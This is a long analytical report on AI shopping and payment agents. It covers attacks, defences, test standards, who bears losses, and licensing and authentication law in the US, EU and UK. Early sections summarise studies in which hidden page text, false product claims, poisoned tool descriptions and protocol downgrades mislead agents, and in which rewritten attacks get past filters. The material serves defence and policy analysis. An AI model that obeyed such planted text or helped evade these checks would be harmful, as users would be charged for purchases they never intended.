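The 2026 security studies include only small comparisons without an attack. Louck and colleagues ran 30 trials with honest product pages on each of two other agent platforms, and the agent never picked the more expensive product. This is reassuring for a choice between two similar items, but an agent with an error rate of almost 10% could still complete 30 trials without a mistake. The trials also don't cover vague requests, such as the "good seat" at a concert.

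The results for false claims matter here too, because a claim can be false by mistake. A shop may forget to remove an old out-of-stock notice, and an agent that accepts such claims without checking will be misled just as it would be by a lie. Claude Opus 5's habit of asking the merchant would help with both lies and honest errors.

### What each defense stops

Filtering hostile text before the model reads it is a weak defense. Louck and colleagues built a filter that wrongly flagged 12% of the harmless text in a deliberately varied test. When they let other AI models rewrite the attacks, 79% of the attacks aimed at the basket got past the filter. Google (2026), in guidance for developers of browser agents, recommends limiting how much outside text an agent reads. This gives attackers less room, but they can still make a false claim about stock in one sentence.

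The other defenses act on what the agent does.

| Defense | What it stops | What it costs | What gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tight limits in the mandate | Unlisted payees, prices above the ceiling and, with an item list, extra goods | The user has to know in advance what she wants, and the agent misses some good offers | A worse choice within the limits |
| Deterministic checks of the basket | Items and prices that differ from what the shop displayed | Milliseconds of computing, and a reliable record of what the agent saw | False claims in the display itself, and bugs in the checking code |
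| Human approval above a threshold | Large or unexpected spending, if the user reads the request | Interruptions, and failed purchases when she doesn't answer | Purchases below the threshold, and requests she approves without reading |
| Anomaly detection | Unusual patterns, such as hundreds of identical purchases | False alarms, and collection of the user's spending history | One plausible bad purchase |
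| Separation of reasoning from execution | Theft or misuse of keys and card details by a misled model | Changes to wallets and other software | A bad purchase that the model requests in the normal way |

Louck and colleagues' own defense checks the basket against a record of the products, prices and currencies that the agent saw. It rejected all seven kinds of altered basket they tested, with no false alarms. It also accepted all 68 baskets in which a false claim had changed the agent's choice, because those baskets matched what the agent had been shown. The defense depends on the agent keeping an honest record. A misled agent may not, so ordinary code that the model can't change should keep the record.

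An added approval rule flagged all 68 remaining cases. It requires the user to confirm if the agent picks anything more expensive than the cheapest product that meets her request. The rule also interrupted 16 of 24 legitimate purchases where the more expensive product was the right one. In the other eight, the user had stated a budget, which the rule treats as approval to spend up to that amount.

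For the shopper with the $100 limit, a budget would remove the interruptions but also reduce coverage, contrary to what the paper claims. Her budget would count as approval of the $95 pair, and nobody would tell her about the $70 pair. A better version would still show her the cheaper match when the difference is large, say more than 20%, even if both are within her budget, though this would bring back some of the interruptions.

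An approval threshold needs a total budget alongside it. If an agent needs approval only for purchases above $50, it can make twenty bad purchases at $49 each and spend $980 without requesting approval.

Anomaly detection could flag those twenty purchases, but there is little evidence yet of how well it works for agents. Mao and colleagues consider monitoring over days or weeks immature. Anomaly detection also needs trustworthy data. Aviv and colleagues found that in AP2's reference code, the shopping agent itself writes the risk data that other firms use to spot fraud, and nobody checks where the data came from. A thief who runs the agent can describe a stolen card as low risk. Aviv and colleagues propose that firms accept risk data only if an authorized source has signed it.

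Separating reasoning from execution works best against theft of payment details. In Louck and colleagues' version, the agent can't specify an account, so a misled model can't request someone else's card. The wallet identifies the customer from her login and returns a single-use token for that customer, basket and merchant. A simpler fix, which every wallet should adopt anyway, is to refuse any request about an account other than the logged-in customer's.

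A second language model could review each purchase, but text that misleads the first model could also mislead the second. Mao and colleagues also rate the cost of this review as very high.

### What a standard could require and test

No standard can require that an agent never be misled, because nobody knows how to build one. A standard could require firms to limit the damage and to measure how often their agents fail. The studies suggest these requirements:

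1. **Compulsory limits.** AP2's software finds no violation when a mandate's list of limits is empty. For purchases in the user's absence, it should instead refuse any mandate without a maximum amount and a list of payees, unless the user has explicitly agreed to leave one out.
2. **An exact approval screen.** The screen should show the highest amount the agent could spend and state clearly if it may pay anyone. A test can feed the screen a draft that exceeds the user's stated limit and confirm that the screen rejects it.
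3. **Paired tests of the agent.** A tester gives the agent the same products with and without a misleading claim and publishes both error rates. Ruling out an error rate above 1% with 95% confidence takes about 300 trials without a single error.
4. **Secret and changing test material.** Developers can train a model on a public test until it passes. Better wording nearly tripled the success of one attack on AP2, so a fixed set of old attacks would make an agent look safer than it is.
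5. **New results after each update.** Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite replaced 2.5 Flash-Lite, and the success rate of the false product claim rose from 23% to 73%. A certificate for "the agent" means little unless it names the model version.
6. **Tests of the surrounding software.** These should include two simultaneous requests to use one token, a request about another customer's account, and a token that someone has already withdrawn.
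7. **No silent return to an older version.** Aviv and colleagues tricked an agent into dealing with a merchant endpoint that supported only AP2 version 0.1, which removed the newer protections against reused permissions. The agent should have ended the transaction.

Automated tools can do only some of this testing. Aviv and colleagues built a scanner that combines code analysis, comparison of the different parties' software, and simulated attacks. On their own test system it found 14 of 18 known weaknesses, and each of the three methods found at least one that the other two missed. It failed to find poisoned tool descriptions in one setup and misleading context in another. A certification scheme that relied on a single scanner would miss some of the attacks described here.

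## Who bears the loss when an agent buys the wrong thing

Tests and limits reduce bad purchases, but some will still go through. Suppose a woman tells her agent to book a refundable flight for less than $400, and it books a non-refundable one for $450. The mistake costs her about $50 if she takes the flight, or the whole $450 if her plans change.

Overspending is easier to prevent than the purchase of a non-refundable ticket by mistake. If the user signed a mandate with a $400 maximum, her wallet should refuse a $450 payment, and it has malfunctioned if it doesn't. But AP2 version 0.2 has no field for refundability, so a non-refundable ticket at $390 would pass every check.

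Who pays depends largely on the cause:

- **Vague instruction:** she only asked for "something flexible, around $400".
- **Model error:** her instruction was clear, and the agent got it wrong.
- **Hostile web page:** hidden text on a travel blog persuaded the agent that the fare was refundable and that her limit excluded taxes.
- **Stolen key:** a thief used the agent's secret key to buy the ticket.
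- **False listing:** the airline listed a refundable fare at $390, then sold her a non-refundable one at $450.

If she notices quickly, the cause may not matter. A US Department of Transportation rule requires airlines either to hold a fare for 24 hours or to give a full refund to customers who cancel within 24 hours, as long as the flight is at least a week away. The rule covers bookings made with the airline itself, not with a travel site. An agent that reports each purchase immediately therefore gives its user time to cancel. In Worldpay research cited by The Payments Association, 58% of UK consumers called the ability to cancel within 24 hours essential.

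Suppose, though, that she notices on the third day.

### Unauthorized or just mistaken

Payment law generally requires banks to refund unauthorized payments, but not authorized payments made by mistake.

In the US, Regulation E covers debit cards and electronic transfers from consumers' accounts. An unauthorized transfer is one that "a person other than the consumer" starts without actual authority and that brings the consumer no benefit, according to the text in BankersOnline's *Part 1005*. The definition excludes anyone to whom the consumer gave her card, code or other means of access, until she tells the bank that this person no longer has permission. The official commentary, in CFPB's *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions*, applies this to a family member or co-worker who exceeds the authority given. The consumer is then "fully liable". (The CFPB is the US consumer finance regulator.)

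It isn't obvious how this applies to software, because the text of Regulation E on Lexaris defines a person as a human being or an organization. A court could treat the agent as the woman's tool, which would mean she made the transfer herself. Or it could treat the agent provider as the person she gave access to, so the rule about family members would apply. Both readings are untested, but she bears the loss under either one, even if her instruction was clear.

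A thief who steals the key has no authority to make payments, so the transfer is unauthorized. If the thief took a card or code, the account holder owes at most $50 under federal rules in the eCFR if she tells the bank within two business days of learning of the theft. If she waits longer, the cap rises to $500, and she can lose more if she doesn't report the transfer within 60 days of the statement that shows it. Her liability depends only on how quickly she reports, and under CFPB commentary, a bank's contract can't increase it. The bank also has to prove that a disputed transfer was authorized.

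It is less clear whether the agent's key counts as a means of access. The commentary describes a means of access as something a consumer may use to start a transfer, but only the agent uses this key. If the key doesn't count, she may owe nothing as long as she reports the transfer within those 60 days.

The hostile page is the hardest case. The attacker never had her card or the key, and an agent with genuine access made the payment. Her bank would argue that she gave the agent that access. She would argue that a fraudster made the transfer through her hijacked agent. CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* treat some transfers pushed out of an account as unauthorized, for example when a fraudster obtains a consumer's login and sends the money. A consumer who is tricked into sending money herself generally doesn't get this protection. A hijacked agent resembles both cases, and how the rules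 apply to it is untested.

James Simcox of the payments company Equals expects criminals to run agent platforms that people sign up to and authorize, according to Payment Expert's *Agentic commerce is built. The rulebook isn’t* (2026). Under the commentary, a transfer is unauthorized if the person making it got the consumer's card or code through fraud. The odd result is that her bank might have to refund her if her agent was a scam from the start, but not if it was an honest product that made a mistake.

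### What a credit card adds

Regulation Z, which covers credit cards, limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorized use to $50. A charge is unauthorized only if the person who made it had no actual, implied or apparent authority. Apparent authority arises when the cardholder's own conduct gives others reason to believe that someone may act for her. An agent that she has given her card probably has apparent authority. The commentary on Regulation Z has a similar rule about family members and co-workers.

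In *Minskoff v. American Express* (1996), a federal appeals court held that a cardholder who failed to examine his statements could give a thief apparent authority for later charges. Someone who lets an agent do her shopping and stops reading her statements takes the same risk.

A credit card is more useful when the seller is at fault. Regulation Z treats a charge for services "not delivered ... as agreed" as a billing error. The cardholder has 60 days from the first statement showing the charge to complain in writing, and she can withhold the disputed amount while the card issuer investigates. She can also use her claims against the airline as a defense against the card issuer, if she first tries to settle with the airline. This defense applies only to purchases above $50 and, in most cases, only to those made in her home state or within 100 miles of her address. State law determines where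 an online purchase takes place.

Neither right helps much with a model error, because the airline delivered exactly the ticket it described. Both help with the false listing.

Regulation E has no equivalent for debit cards. According to the CFPB, its definition of an error includes unauthorized and incorrect transfers but not disputes about what the consumer bought. The consumer could call the transfer incorrect if the agent approved $390 and the airline took $450, but not if the amount was right and only the refund terms were false.

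Stablecoins may fall outside Regulation E. In January 2025, the CFPB proposed interpreting the regulation to cover some digital-currency wallets, but it withdrew the proposal in May. If a consumer holds the coins in a wallet that only she controls, she has no bank to refund her anyway.

For a US consumer, the results look roughly like this:

| Cause | Credit card | Debit card | Bank transfer | Stablecoin |
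|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague instruction | She pays | She pays | She pays | She pays |
| Model error | She probably pays, with a possible claim against the agent provider (untested) | Same (untested) | Same (untested) | Same (untested) |
| Hostile page | She probably pays, unless a court treats it as fraud by the attacker (untested) | Same (untested) | Same (untested) | She pays, unless someone catches the attacker |
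| Stolen key | The bank pays all but $50 at most | The bank pays all but $50, or more if she reports late | Same as debit card | She usually pays; whether Regulation E applies is disputed |
| False listing | The airline pays, after a billing-error claim or chargeback | The airline pays, if a chargeback succeeds | The airline owes her a refund, but she has to pursue it herself | Same as bank transfer |

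In the first two rows, the payment rail makes almost no difference to who bears the loss. Credit cards offer more protection because of rules about thieves and sellers, but a model error involves neither.

These rights are for consumers. A company that pays by bank transfer usually agrees on a security procedure with its bank. If the procedure is commercially reasonable and the bank follows it in good faith, US commercial law generally lets the bank treat the payment as the company's own, even if a thief sent it. The company can avoid the loss by proving that the thief didn't get in through its staff or anything else it controls.

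### Is she bound to the airline?

The payment rules determine what her bank owes her. Whether she has a contract with the airline is a separate question.

In the US, the main source is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), which every state except New York has adopted. UETA defines an electronic agent as a program that acts "without review or action by an individual". Under Section 14, two such programs can form a contract even if no person knew what the programs were doing or saw the terms. The airline's booking system and her agent are both electronic agents, so the lack of human review does not by itself cancel the ticket.

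That doesn't fully settle whether the contract is hers. Section 9 attributes an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act, but the record's effect depends on the circumstances. Legal Context Protocol's *Appendix E*, part of a draft standard for recording contract terms, says courts developed the rules on accepting online terms with human buyers in mind. It reports "no binding authority" on whether a user is bound by a site's published terms when their agent buys from it.

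UETA's rule for mistakes covers a different situation. Under Section 10, an individual can undo an error she makes while dealing with someone else's electronic agent if that agent gave her no chance to prevent or correct it. She must report the error promptly, return what she received and not have benefited from it. This protects a person who types 11 instead of 1 on a site with no confirmation page. Here, the buyer's own agent made the error, and it probably clicked through a confirmation page on the airline's site. A court could extend the rule to her, but the wording is against it.

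Ordinary contract law also lets people out of some contracts made by mistake, mainly when the other side knew or should have known of the mistake. An airline has no reason to suspect that the purchase of a $450 ticket is a mistake. Even an extreme price may not be enough to void a contract. In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), Singapore's highest court upheld automated trades at about 250 times the market rate because the programmer of the winning side's software had not known of the other side's error when he wrote the program.

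The customer is in a much better position when the merchant's software makes a false statement. In a 2024 Canadian case, Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer wrong information about claiming a discount after his trip. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Gilbert + Tobin's *Agentic commerce can the law of contract adapt* recounts that the tribunal treated the chatbot as a tool and part of the airline's website, and the airline had to pay. The small-claims decision binds no other court, but the same reasoning probably makes a customer's agent the customer's tool, which would leave the customer responsible for its mistakes.

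### Europe and the UK

In the EU, the second Payment Services Directive (PSD2) still governs these disputes, through national laws. The Payment Services Regulation is meant to replace much of it. Parliament and the Council provisionally agreed on the Regulation in November 2025, but its main rules will take effect only after a transition of well over a year. The UK has its own version of the PSD2 rules in the Payment Services Regulations 2017.

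Under PSD2, a payment is authorized if the payer consented to it in the form she agreed with her bank. If her contract with the bank treats the agent's signature as her consent, the $450 payment is probably authorized. If the agent only used her card details, she has a better argument that she never consented to a payment above $400, though this is untested. The bank must prove that the payment was properly authenticated, and a record that someone used her card isn't necessarily enough to show that she authorized it.

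If the payment was unauthorized, the bank must normally refund it by the end of the next business day. Unlike in the US, a customer can lose the whole amount through carelessness. The bank might argue that giving an AI agent her login was gross negligence. That argument generally fails if the bank didn't require strong customer authentication for the payment, unless the customer acted fraudulently.

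PSD2 also contains an old rule that could help with agent payments. A payer can reclaim an *authorized* payment made through the merchant, such as a card payment, if she didn't approve an exact amount in advance and the final amount was more than she could reasonably have expected. She has eight weeks to ask. The usual examples are hotels and car rental companies, which charge cards for amounts that aren't known in advance. An open mandate fits the first condition well because it sets a limit, not an exact price. Whether $450 is unreasonably high for someone who asked for less than $400 is untested, and the rule doesn't address the refund terms.

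| | US debit card or transfer | US credit card | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most she pays for a theft she reports promptly | $50 | $50 | €50 | £35 |
| Effect of carelessness | None, apart from late reporting | Ignoring statements may count against her | Gross negligence can make her pay everything | Same as the EU |
| Refund of an unexpectedly high authorized amount | No | No | Yes, for some payments through the merchant | Same as the EU |
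| Claim against her bank for the seller's breach | No | Yes, with limits on amount and place | Depends on national law | Yes for credit cards, if the item costs more than £100 and no more than £30,000 |

In the UK, Section 75 of the Consumer Credit Act 1974 gives the customer a claim against the card issuer, which would cover the false listing. But the claim depends on a direct link between the customer, the card issuer and the seller, and an agent provider could break that link by buying the ticket itself and reselling it. The EU and UK right to cancel online purchases within 14 days doesn't cover passenger transport.

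For bank transfers within the UK, banks must reimburse up to £85,000 to most consumers whom a fraudster tricks into paying. The scheme excludes ordinary disputes with genuine sellers, so it wouldn't cover the airline's false listing. If a hostile page led the agent to pay a fake airline, the customer would have to argue that deceiving her agent counts as deceiving her. The EU's new regulation would add refunds for people tricked by someone who pretends to be their bank, but those refunds wouldn't cover a payment to a fake airline.

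### How a chargeback would go

A chargeback reverses a card payment under the network's rules, which apply by contract and often go further than the law. It takes several steps:

1. The cardholder complains to her bank.
2. The bank chooses the category in the network's rules that fits the complaint and takes the money back from the merchant's bank.
3. The merchant's bank takes it from the merchant, usually with a fee.
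4. The merchant accepts the loss or sends evidence that the charge was valid.
5. If the two banks still disagree, the network decides.

Visa's published rules sort disputes into fraud, authorization problems, processing errors and consumer disputes. Consumer disputes include services that never arrived, services that don't match their description, and canceled purchases. The false listing fits "not as described", and the stolen key fits fraud. But these categories predate agents, and none obviously fits a buyer whose own software chose badly. After a model error, the woman may be tempted to falsely report fraud because it is the closest category.

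The most interesting dispute would be over whether the airline can enforce its "non-refundable" term. Visa's rules let a merchant rely on a restrictive refund policy only if it properly disclosed the policy at the time of purchase. Online, that usually means showing the policy during checkout or having the buyer click to accept it. The airline did so, but only software processed the notice. The airline wins if the network treats the agent's click as the cardholder's; otherwise, merchants risk having to refund any non-refundable ticket they sell to an agent.

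In *2026 the Year of the AI Agent Buying Spree*, a presentation for a merchant industry group, Ben-Ami and Kaur (2026) argue that the real challenge is honest mistakes, confused cardholders and buyer's remorse rather than traditional fraud. A customer who regrets a purchase can now blame her agent, and the merchant can't easily show that the agent wasn't at fault.

American Express has come closest to a specific answer. In April 2026 it launched a program for agent purchases, with purchase protection that The Payments Association describes as the first of its kind from a card network. American Express issues most of its own cards, so it can offer this protection more easily than Visa or Mastercard, which would need thousands of banks to agree on who pays.

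### What the agent provider owes

If a human travel agent had ignored clear instructions, the woman might still have had to pay the airline, but she could then have claimed her loss from the travel agent. She can't claim it from software, and the only firm in a comparable position is the AI agent's provider, whose terms of service usually try to exclude such claims.

In *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, an article that GLEIF summarizes, US lawyers expect courts to look first at those terms, which are likely to shift as much responsibility as possible to the user. Business customers have the same problem. Many technology contracts leave them with the risk of whatever an agent does, because suppliers provide the software "as is", according to Clifford Chance's *Agentic AI the liability gap your contracts may not cover* (2026).

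Some retailers, including Target, protect themselves in a similar way by treating an agent's choices as the customer's own, according to PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* (2026). Banks may be doing the same. PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026) reports that in December 2026 regulators were examining whether banks' liability policies for AI agents are unfair.

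Consumer law limits such terms. In the UK, a business that provides a service to a consumer must use reasonable care and skill, and it can't contract out of that duty. If booking flights is a service that the provider performs for her, she could claim that ignoring a clear $400 limit fell short of reasonable care, though this argument is untested. In the US, she would probably have to rely on state law and the wording of the provider's promises.

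Product liability law is less promising, although PYMNTS lists it with negligence as a second path for people who sue over AI agents. US courts often refuse such claims when the only loss is money. The EU's new Product Liability Directive expressly covers software and applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, but it compensates for injury, damaged property and lost data, not for purely financial losses such as an overpriced ticket.

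### Who should pay

One view is that existing law is good enough. Chris Reed, a law professor at Queen Mary University of London, argues in *Autonomy, Responsibility and Agentic AI* that contracts can normally settle what an agent may do and who answers for it, provided the user delegates authority explicitly. According to GLEIF's summary, Reed considers the "responsibility gap" still small, at least in criminal law. GLEIF agrees that the law can allocate losses but thinks the evidence needed to do so is missing. Zhai reaches a similar conclusion for contracts in *Autonomous systems* and finds that even unexpected outputs need no special legal regime.

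The best argument for this view is that courts can already resolve most of the flight example. They have rules for theft, false advertising and badly worded instructions, and a special law for agents could be out of date before it took effect. But existing law serves the user poorly when the model is at fault. It tends to hold her to the purchase from the airline and leave her to recover the money from a provider whose terms disclaim responsibility, and a $450 claim is rarely worth a lawsuit.

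A second view is that the agent provider should pay. In November 2026, a New York enforcement attorney said that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). This was one official's opinion, not a rule. The attorney was speaking at the annual conference of The Clearing House, a bank-owned company that runs US payment systems, on a panel about how banks could verify what shoppers delegate.

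The case for holding the provider liable is strong. Only the provider can fix the agent, and it can spread the cost over all its users. If one booking in a thousand goes wrong and the average loss is $450, full compensation costs 45 cents per booking. The think tank interface points to self-driving cars, where UK law moves responsibility from the driver to the manufacturer or software developer as the driver loses control. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* suggests that some providers may gain an advantage by accepting duties of loyalty and care, because customers would trust them more.

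However, the rule works only if someone can establish what the instructions were. An instruction like "Something flexible, around $400" could support either side. A provider that paid every such claim would attract dishonest ones, and might respond by asking users to approve every purchase, which would remove much of the reason to use an agent. It is also not obvious how the rule would apply to a free, open-source agent that the user runs herself.

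Many payment companies prefer a third view, that users should pay for anything within the limits they set. Simcox and Robert Kraal of the payments firm Silverflow told Payment Expert that they expect this result. Simcox said the cost has to stay with the consumer "because you said go and spend money in a certain place". The rule is easy to apply because a program can check limits in milliseconds, and it lets merchants accept an agent's order without fearing that the customer will later change her mind.

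This rule is weak because the limits capture so little of what people want. She would always bear the loss on a non-refundable $390 ticket, however clearly she had asked for a refundable one. In Kraal's own example, an agent books a flight and a hotel separately, and when the airline cancels the flight, the hotel still charges her. A package holiday would have protected her, but a spending limit would not show whether she had asked for one.

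The last view divides the loss by fault. The provider would pay for model errors, the airline for false listings, the wallet for a limit it didn't check, and the user for vague instructions. If several were at fault, they could share the loss. This is the fairest result when the facts are known, and it gives every party a reason to be careful. It is also by far the most expensive to apply, because working out why an agent relied on a travel blog could take an engineer a day, which costs more than the ticket.

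A reasonable compromise would be to assign small losses by fixed rules and large ones by fault. For a $450 ticket, the provider would refund the user whenever the purchase contradicted her recorded request, and could try to recover the money from whoever misled the agent. The user would bear the loss if her request was vague and the agent interpreted it sensibly. A company's €400,000 transfer is large enough to justify the cost of a full investigation.

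### The evidence a dispute needs

Under any of these views, someone has to establish what happened. Mandates and receipts help, but they mostly show what the parties signed. Each cause of the bad booking leaves its traces somewhere else:

| Cause | What would settle the dispute | Who probably has it |
|---|---|---|
| Vague instruction | Her exact words, and the limits she saw on the approval screen | Agent provider |
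| Model error | Her exact words, and the offer as the agent received it | Agent provider and airline |
| Hostile page | A copy of the page as the agent read it, including hidden text | Agent provider, if it kept one |
| Stolen key | Records of when and where someone used the key | Agent provider or its cloud company |
| False listing | The advertised fare and the final signed offer | Airline, and perhaps the agent provider |

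The agent provider has most of the evidence in four of the five cases, so a useful rule would be to presume that the user's account is correct if the provider can't produce her original request. That would give providers a reason to keep good records, though it would somewhat reduce their users' privacy.

The Legal Context Protocol (LCP) is meant to record the seller's terms, which none of the above does. The American Arbitration Association and the software company Integra Ledger maintain it, and its founding contributors include Google, IBM and Circle. The association announced it on 24 June 2026, and the specification's overview describes it as draft version 1.4.

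An airline that adopts LCP puts a small file at a fixed address on its website. According to Legal Context Protocol's *The Standard*, the file has only one compulsory field, the address of a document that contains the terms. Everything else is optional and comes in levels:

1. **Terms the agent can find.** This doesn't show which version applied when the agent bought the ticket.
2. **A hash of the terms, recorded with the payment.** Neither side can later substitute a different document, but the buyer's consent is still only implied.
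3. **A signature over that hash with the buyer's key.** This shows that someone accepted these exact terms. Whether the agent had authority to accept them is still a legal question.
4. **Details for disputes.** The file can name the governing jurisdiction, a dispute procedure and a contact for returns. Consumer law can still override those terms.

At level 2 or above, the agent checks the airline's terms against the quoted hash before it books, and both sides keep a copy in case they disagree about the refund policy.

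The American Arbitration Association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol* states that the protocol (LCP) does not make an agreement enforceable and does not slow or block a purchase. But PYMNTS reports that LCP stops high-value or unfamiliar purchases until a person approves them. PYMNTS is probably describing the draft's optional buyer-side policy, which defines what an agent may accept. An airline's LCP file alone wouldn't have stopped the $450 booking.

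LCP could even make things worse for the woman with the wrong ticket. If the terms describe the fare as non-refundable, the record proves that the airline disclosed this and, at level 3, that her agent accepted it. The record would help her dispute the false listing only if the terms document promised a refund. The hash doesn't cover claims elsewhere on the booking page, so to prove a false one she would need a copy of the page, or a signed offer that includes the refund policy, which AP2 allows but doesn't require.

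The arbitration association also stands to gain from a standard that can direct disputes to arbitration. Arbitration may suit two companies in different countries, since courts in most of the world enforce arbitration awards. A consumer with a $450 claim is usually better off taking it to her card issuer, which charges her nothing.

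## How financial regulators treat payments started by agents

Financial regulators license activities such as moving money or issuing cards. Running an AI agent isn't a listed activity in EU, UK or US payment law, so whether an agent provider needs a license depends on what its agent does with the money. The provider may have no license, minimum amount of capital or supervisor, while the card issuer that handles a complaint about an agent's purchase has all three.

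### Three agents and their licenses

Suppose one agent fills in a shop's checkout page with the shopper's card token, a second tells her bank to send the money, and a third holds stablecoins and spends them on data.

The first agent probably needs no license, because EU law exempts technical services that support a payment, as long as the firm never holds the money. The planned Payment Services Regulation keeps this exemption. Its final compromise text, in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), applies it to "pass-through" wallets that turn an existing card into a token. The wallet must store no money, and its provider must have contracts with the firms that issue the cards. An agent that types a saved card number into a web page has no such contract, so it is less certain that the exemption applies.

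The draft treats issuing the agent's own wallet as a payment service if the shopper loads €200 into it, or if it tops itself up from her card during the purchase. Freshfields' *Agentic AI in the payments chain* (2026) describes pre-funded "AI wallets" as a way to let agents pay without approval for each payment. A fixed balance is one of the simplest ways to limit her losses, but it also brings the provider under payment regulation.

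Providers may also try to use the draft's exemption for commercial agents, which covers firms that negotiate or conclude a sale for only the buyer or only the seller, even if they handle the client's money. A provider that acts only for the shopper might qualify, but a platform that acts for both sides and leaves them no real room to negotiate would not. The European Banking Authority (EBA), which coordinates national bank supervisors, has to write guidelines on this exemption, and AI shopping agents would be an obvious case to include.

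A firm whose agent tells a bank to pay on a customer's behalf needs a license in the EU and the UK, or a licensed partner. Both systems regulate this as a *payment initiation service*, even if the firm never touches the money. Logging in with the customer's password doesn't remove the requirement, and the European Commission's 2023 proposal for a new payment services regulation would ban that practice, known as screen scraping, except when the bank's interface for licensed firms is down. If the customer runs an open-source agent on her own laptop, however, there may be no service provider to license.

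The rules for the third agent depend mainly on who controls the keys to the wallet. EU law treats a stablecoin tied to one official currency as electronic money, so a crypto firm that transfers such coins for customers may be providing a payment service. In June 2025, the EBA advised national authorities to give these firms nine months to apply for payment authorization. That period ended on 2 March 2026, and the EBA (2026) issued an opinion in February on what authorities should do next. More than 100 crypto firms had come forward by then, according to Regulation Tomorrow (2026).

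The new EU regulation would exempt transfers between two wallets that their owners control themselves, with no intermediary on either side. It would cover transfers from a wallet that a provider controls. The x402 facilitator, which submits a signed transfer to the ledger without holding the money, is harder to classify. If it counts as an intermediary, many payments between machines would lose the exemption.

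In the US, a money transmitter is broadly a firm that accepts money, or a substitute for it, from one person and passes it to another. It has to register with FinCEN, the Treasury's anti-money-laundering bureau, and get licenses from most states where it has customers. FinCEN's 2019 guidance on virtual currencies bases the classification on who controls the coins, so a firm that holds them for customers is a money transmitter, but one that only supplies software for a wallet the user controls is not.

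| What the agent does | EU | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fills in a checkout with a card token | Probably no license | Probably no license | Usually no license |
| Instructs a bank | Payment initiation license | Payment initiation license | Usually no license if the provider never receives the money |
| Spends stablecoins the provider holds | Crypto license, and usually payment authorization | Anti-money-laundering registration; no payment license yet | FinCEN registration and state licenses |
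| Spends stablecoins only the user controls | Probably no license | Probably no license | Probably no license |

HM Treasury's *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation* (2026) proposes to regulate payments in stablecoins issued in the UK, and perhaps later in coins from countries with similar rules. Other foreign coins would remain under separate crypto rules. A British company whose agent buys data with a dollar stablecoin issued in the US could therefore have less protection than if the agent had paid with a stablecoin issued in the UK.

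A UK provider may face supervision even without a payment license. Freshfields notes that the Treasury can designate a technology firm as a critical third party if its failure could threaten the financial system. This power is meant for very large suppliers rather than startups.

### Can a sleeping shopper authenticate a payment?

Strong customer authentication has two parts, and advance approval satisfies only one of them. The first, the two-factor test, requires the bank to check at least two of three things: something the customer knows, something she has and something she is. A fingerprint scan on her registered phone provides the last two.

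The second part, *dynamic linking*, applies to online payments. The bank must tell the customer the amount and the payee, then generate a code that works only for that amount and payee.

A shopper who approves the final basket on her phone can pass both tests. One who approves "running shoes, under €100, any shop" before bed passes only the first, because there is no final price or payee to show her when she scans her fingerprint. She isn't available to scan it again when the agent finds a pair for €92 at three in the morning.

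A narrower instruction is more likely to meet the EU's authentication rules. For card payments, EU technical standards let the authentication code cover a sum that the customer agrees to have blocked on her card, as often happens at hotels. If she names one shop and agrees to a €100 block, a €92 charge would probably comply. But the bank may have to keep her €100 blocked for weeks while the agent waits for a sale.

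Most purchases in the user's absence will have to rely on exemptions. These are the main ones in the EU:

| Route | Main condition | How well it suits an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Low value | At most €30; the bank must authenticate again after €100 in total or five payments | Fine for a few small purchases, but a busy agent uses up five payments in seconds |
| Low risk | At most €500, with lower ceilings for firms that have more fraud | Good for shoes, if the payment firms accept the risk |
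| Trusted payee | The customer has put the payee on a list at her bank | Good for a regular grocer, useless for "any shop" |
| Recurring payment | Same amount, same payee | Good for subscriptions, not for weekly groceries |
| Corporate process | A payment system open only to businesses, which the regulator accepts as equally secure | Probably the best fit for a company's treasury agent |

Banks don't have to use an exemption. The low-risk exemption may also be less available to agents because it depends on fraud monitoring. Freshfields notes that many fraud systems treat a rapid series of payment requests as a sign of a stolen account, and a legitimate agent can produce the same pattern.

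Merchant-initiated payments are another possibility. The customer authenticates once, when she agrees that a merchant may charge her later, and the merchant then starts each payment. This works for a grocer who delivers every week, but poorly for an agent that chooses the shop and places the order, because it's hard to argue that the merchant started that payment. The law firm Ashurst says authentication is necessary both when an agent sets up an agreement for later charges and when it initiates a payment for the user. According to Arthur Cox, another law firm, the new EU regulation clarifies the treatment of merchant-initiated payments.

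Freshfields suggests giving the agent a time-limited, narrowly scoped token that shows the user has already authenticated. The agent could then prove the user's identity without holding the user's credentials. This wouldn't meet the dynamic linking requirement, though, if the token is issued before the shop sets the price, because the token can't contain a price that doesn't exist yet. Freshfields concludes that no current rule explicitly covers authentication started by a non-human, and that firms may need to ask their regulator.

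Under the draft EU regulation, a technical firm that provides and verifies authentication factors needs an outsourcing agreement with the bank or other payment provider. An agent provider that scans fingerprints on its own approval screen would probably need such agreements with its users' banks. AP2 lets an agent provider sign on the user's behalf, but a European bank can't simply accept that signature in place of its own check.

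The Reserve Bank of India's binding rules on recurring payments already allow a limited form of advance approval, in which a customer authenticates once and sets a maximum for a merchant's later charges. Since 2022, most charges up to ₹15,000 have needed no further authentication, but the customer must get at least 24 hours' notice and a chance to opt out. The notice period is a good safeguard for an electricity bill, but an agent waiting for a price to drop would often miss the lower price during those 24 hours.

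### Money-laundering checks when both sides are software

Anti-money-laundering law requires regulated firms to identify their customers, and the customer is the person or company behind the agent. If an agent buys shoes by card, the same firms have to do the checks as if the shopper had bought them herself. Her bank has already identified her, and the shop's bank has identified the shop.

Sanctions law binds ordinary companies as well as financial institutions. US authorities can penalize a company for paying a blocked supplier even if nobody there knew who the supplier was. This also applies when an agent chose the supplier, so a company that lets agents choose suppliers should use program code to check each new payee before the payment goes out.

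Stablecoin payments between machines have a real gap. Suppose an agent pays a registry $0.40 for a company record:

- **Both wallets are with licensed firms.** Each firm identifies its own customer. In the EU, the payer's firm must also send details of the payer and the payee with the transfer. This rule has no minimum amount, so it applies even to $0.40.
- **One wallet is with a licensed firm.** That firm checks its own customer and has to collect information about the other side.
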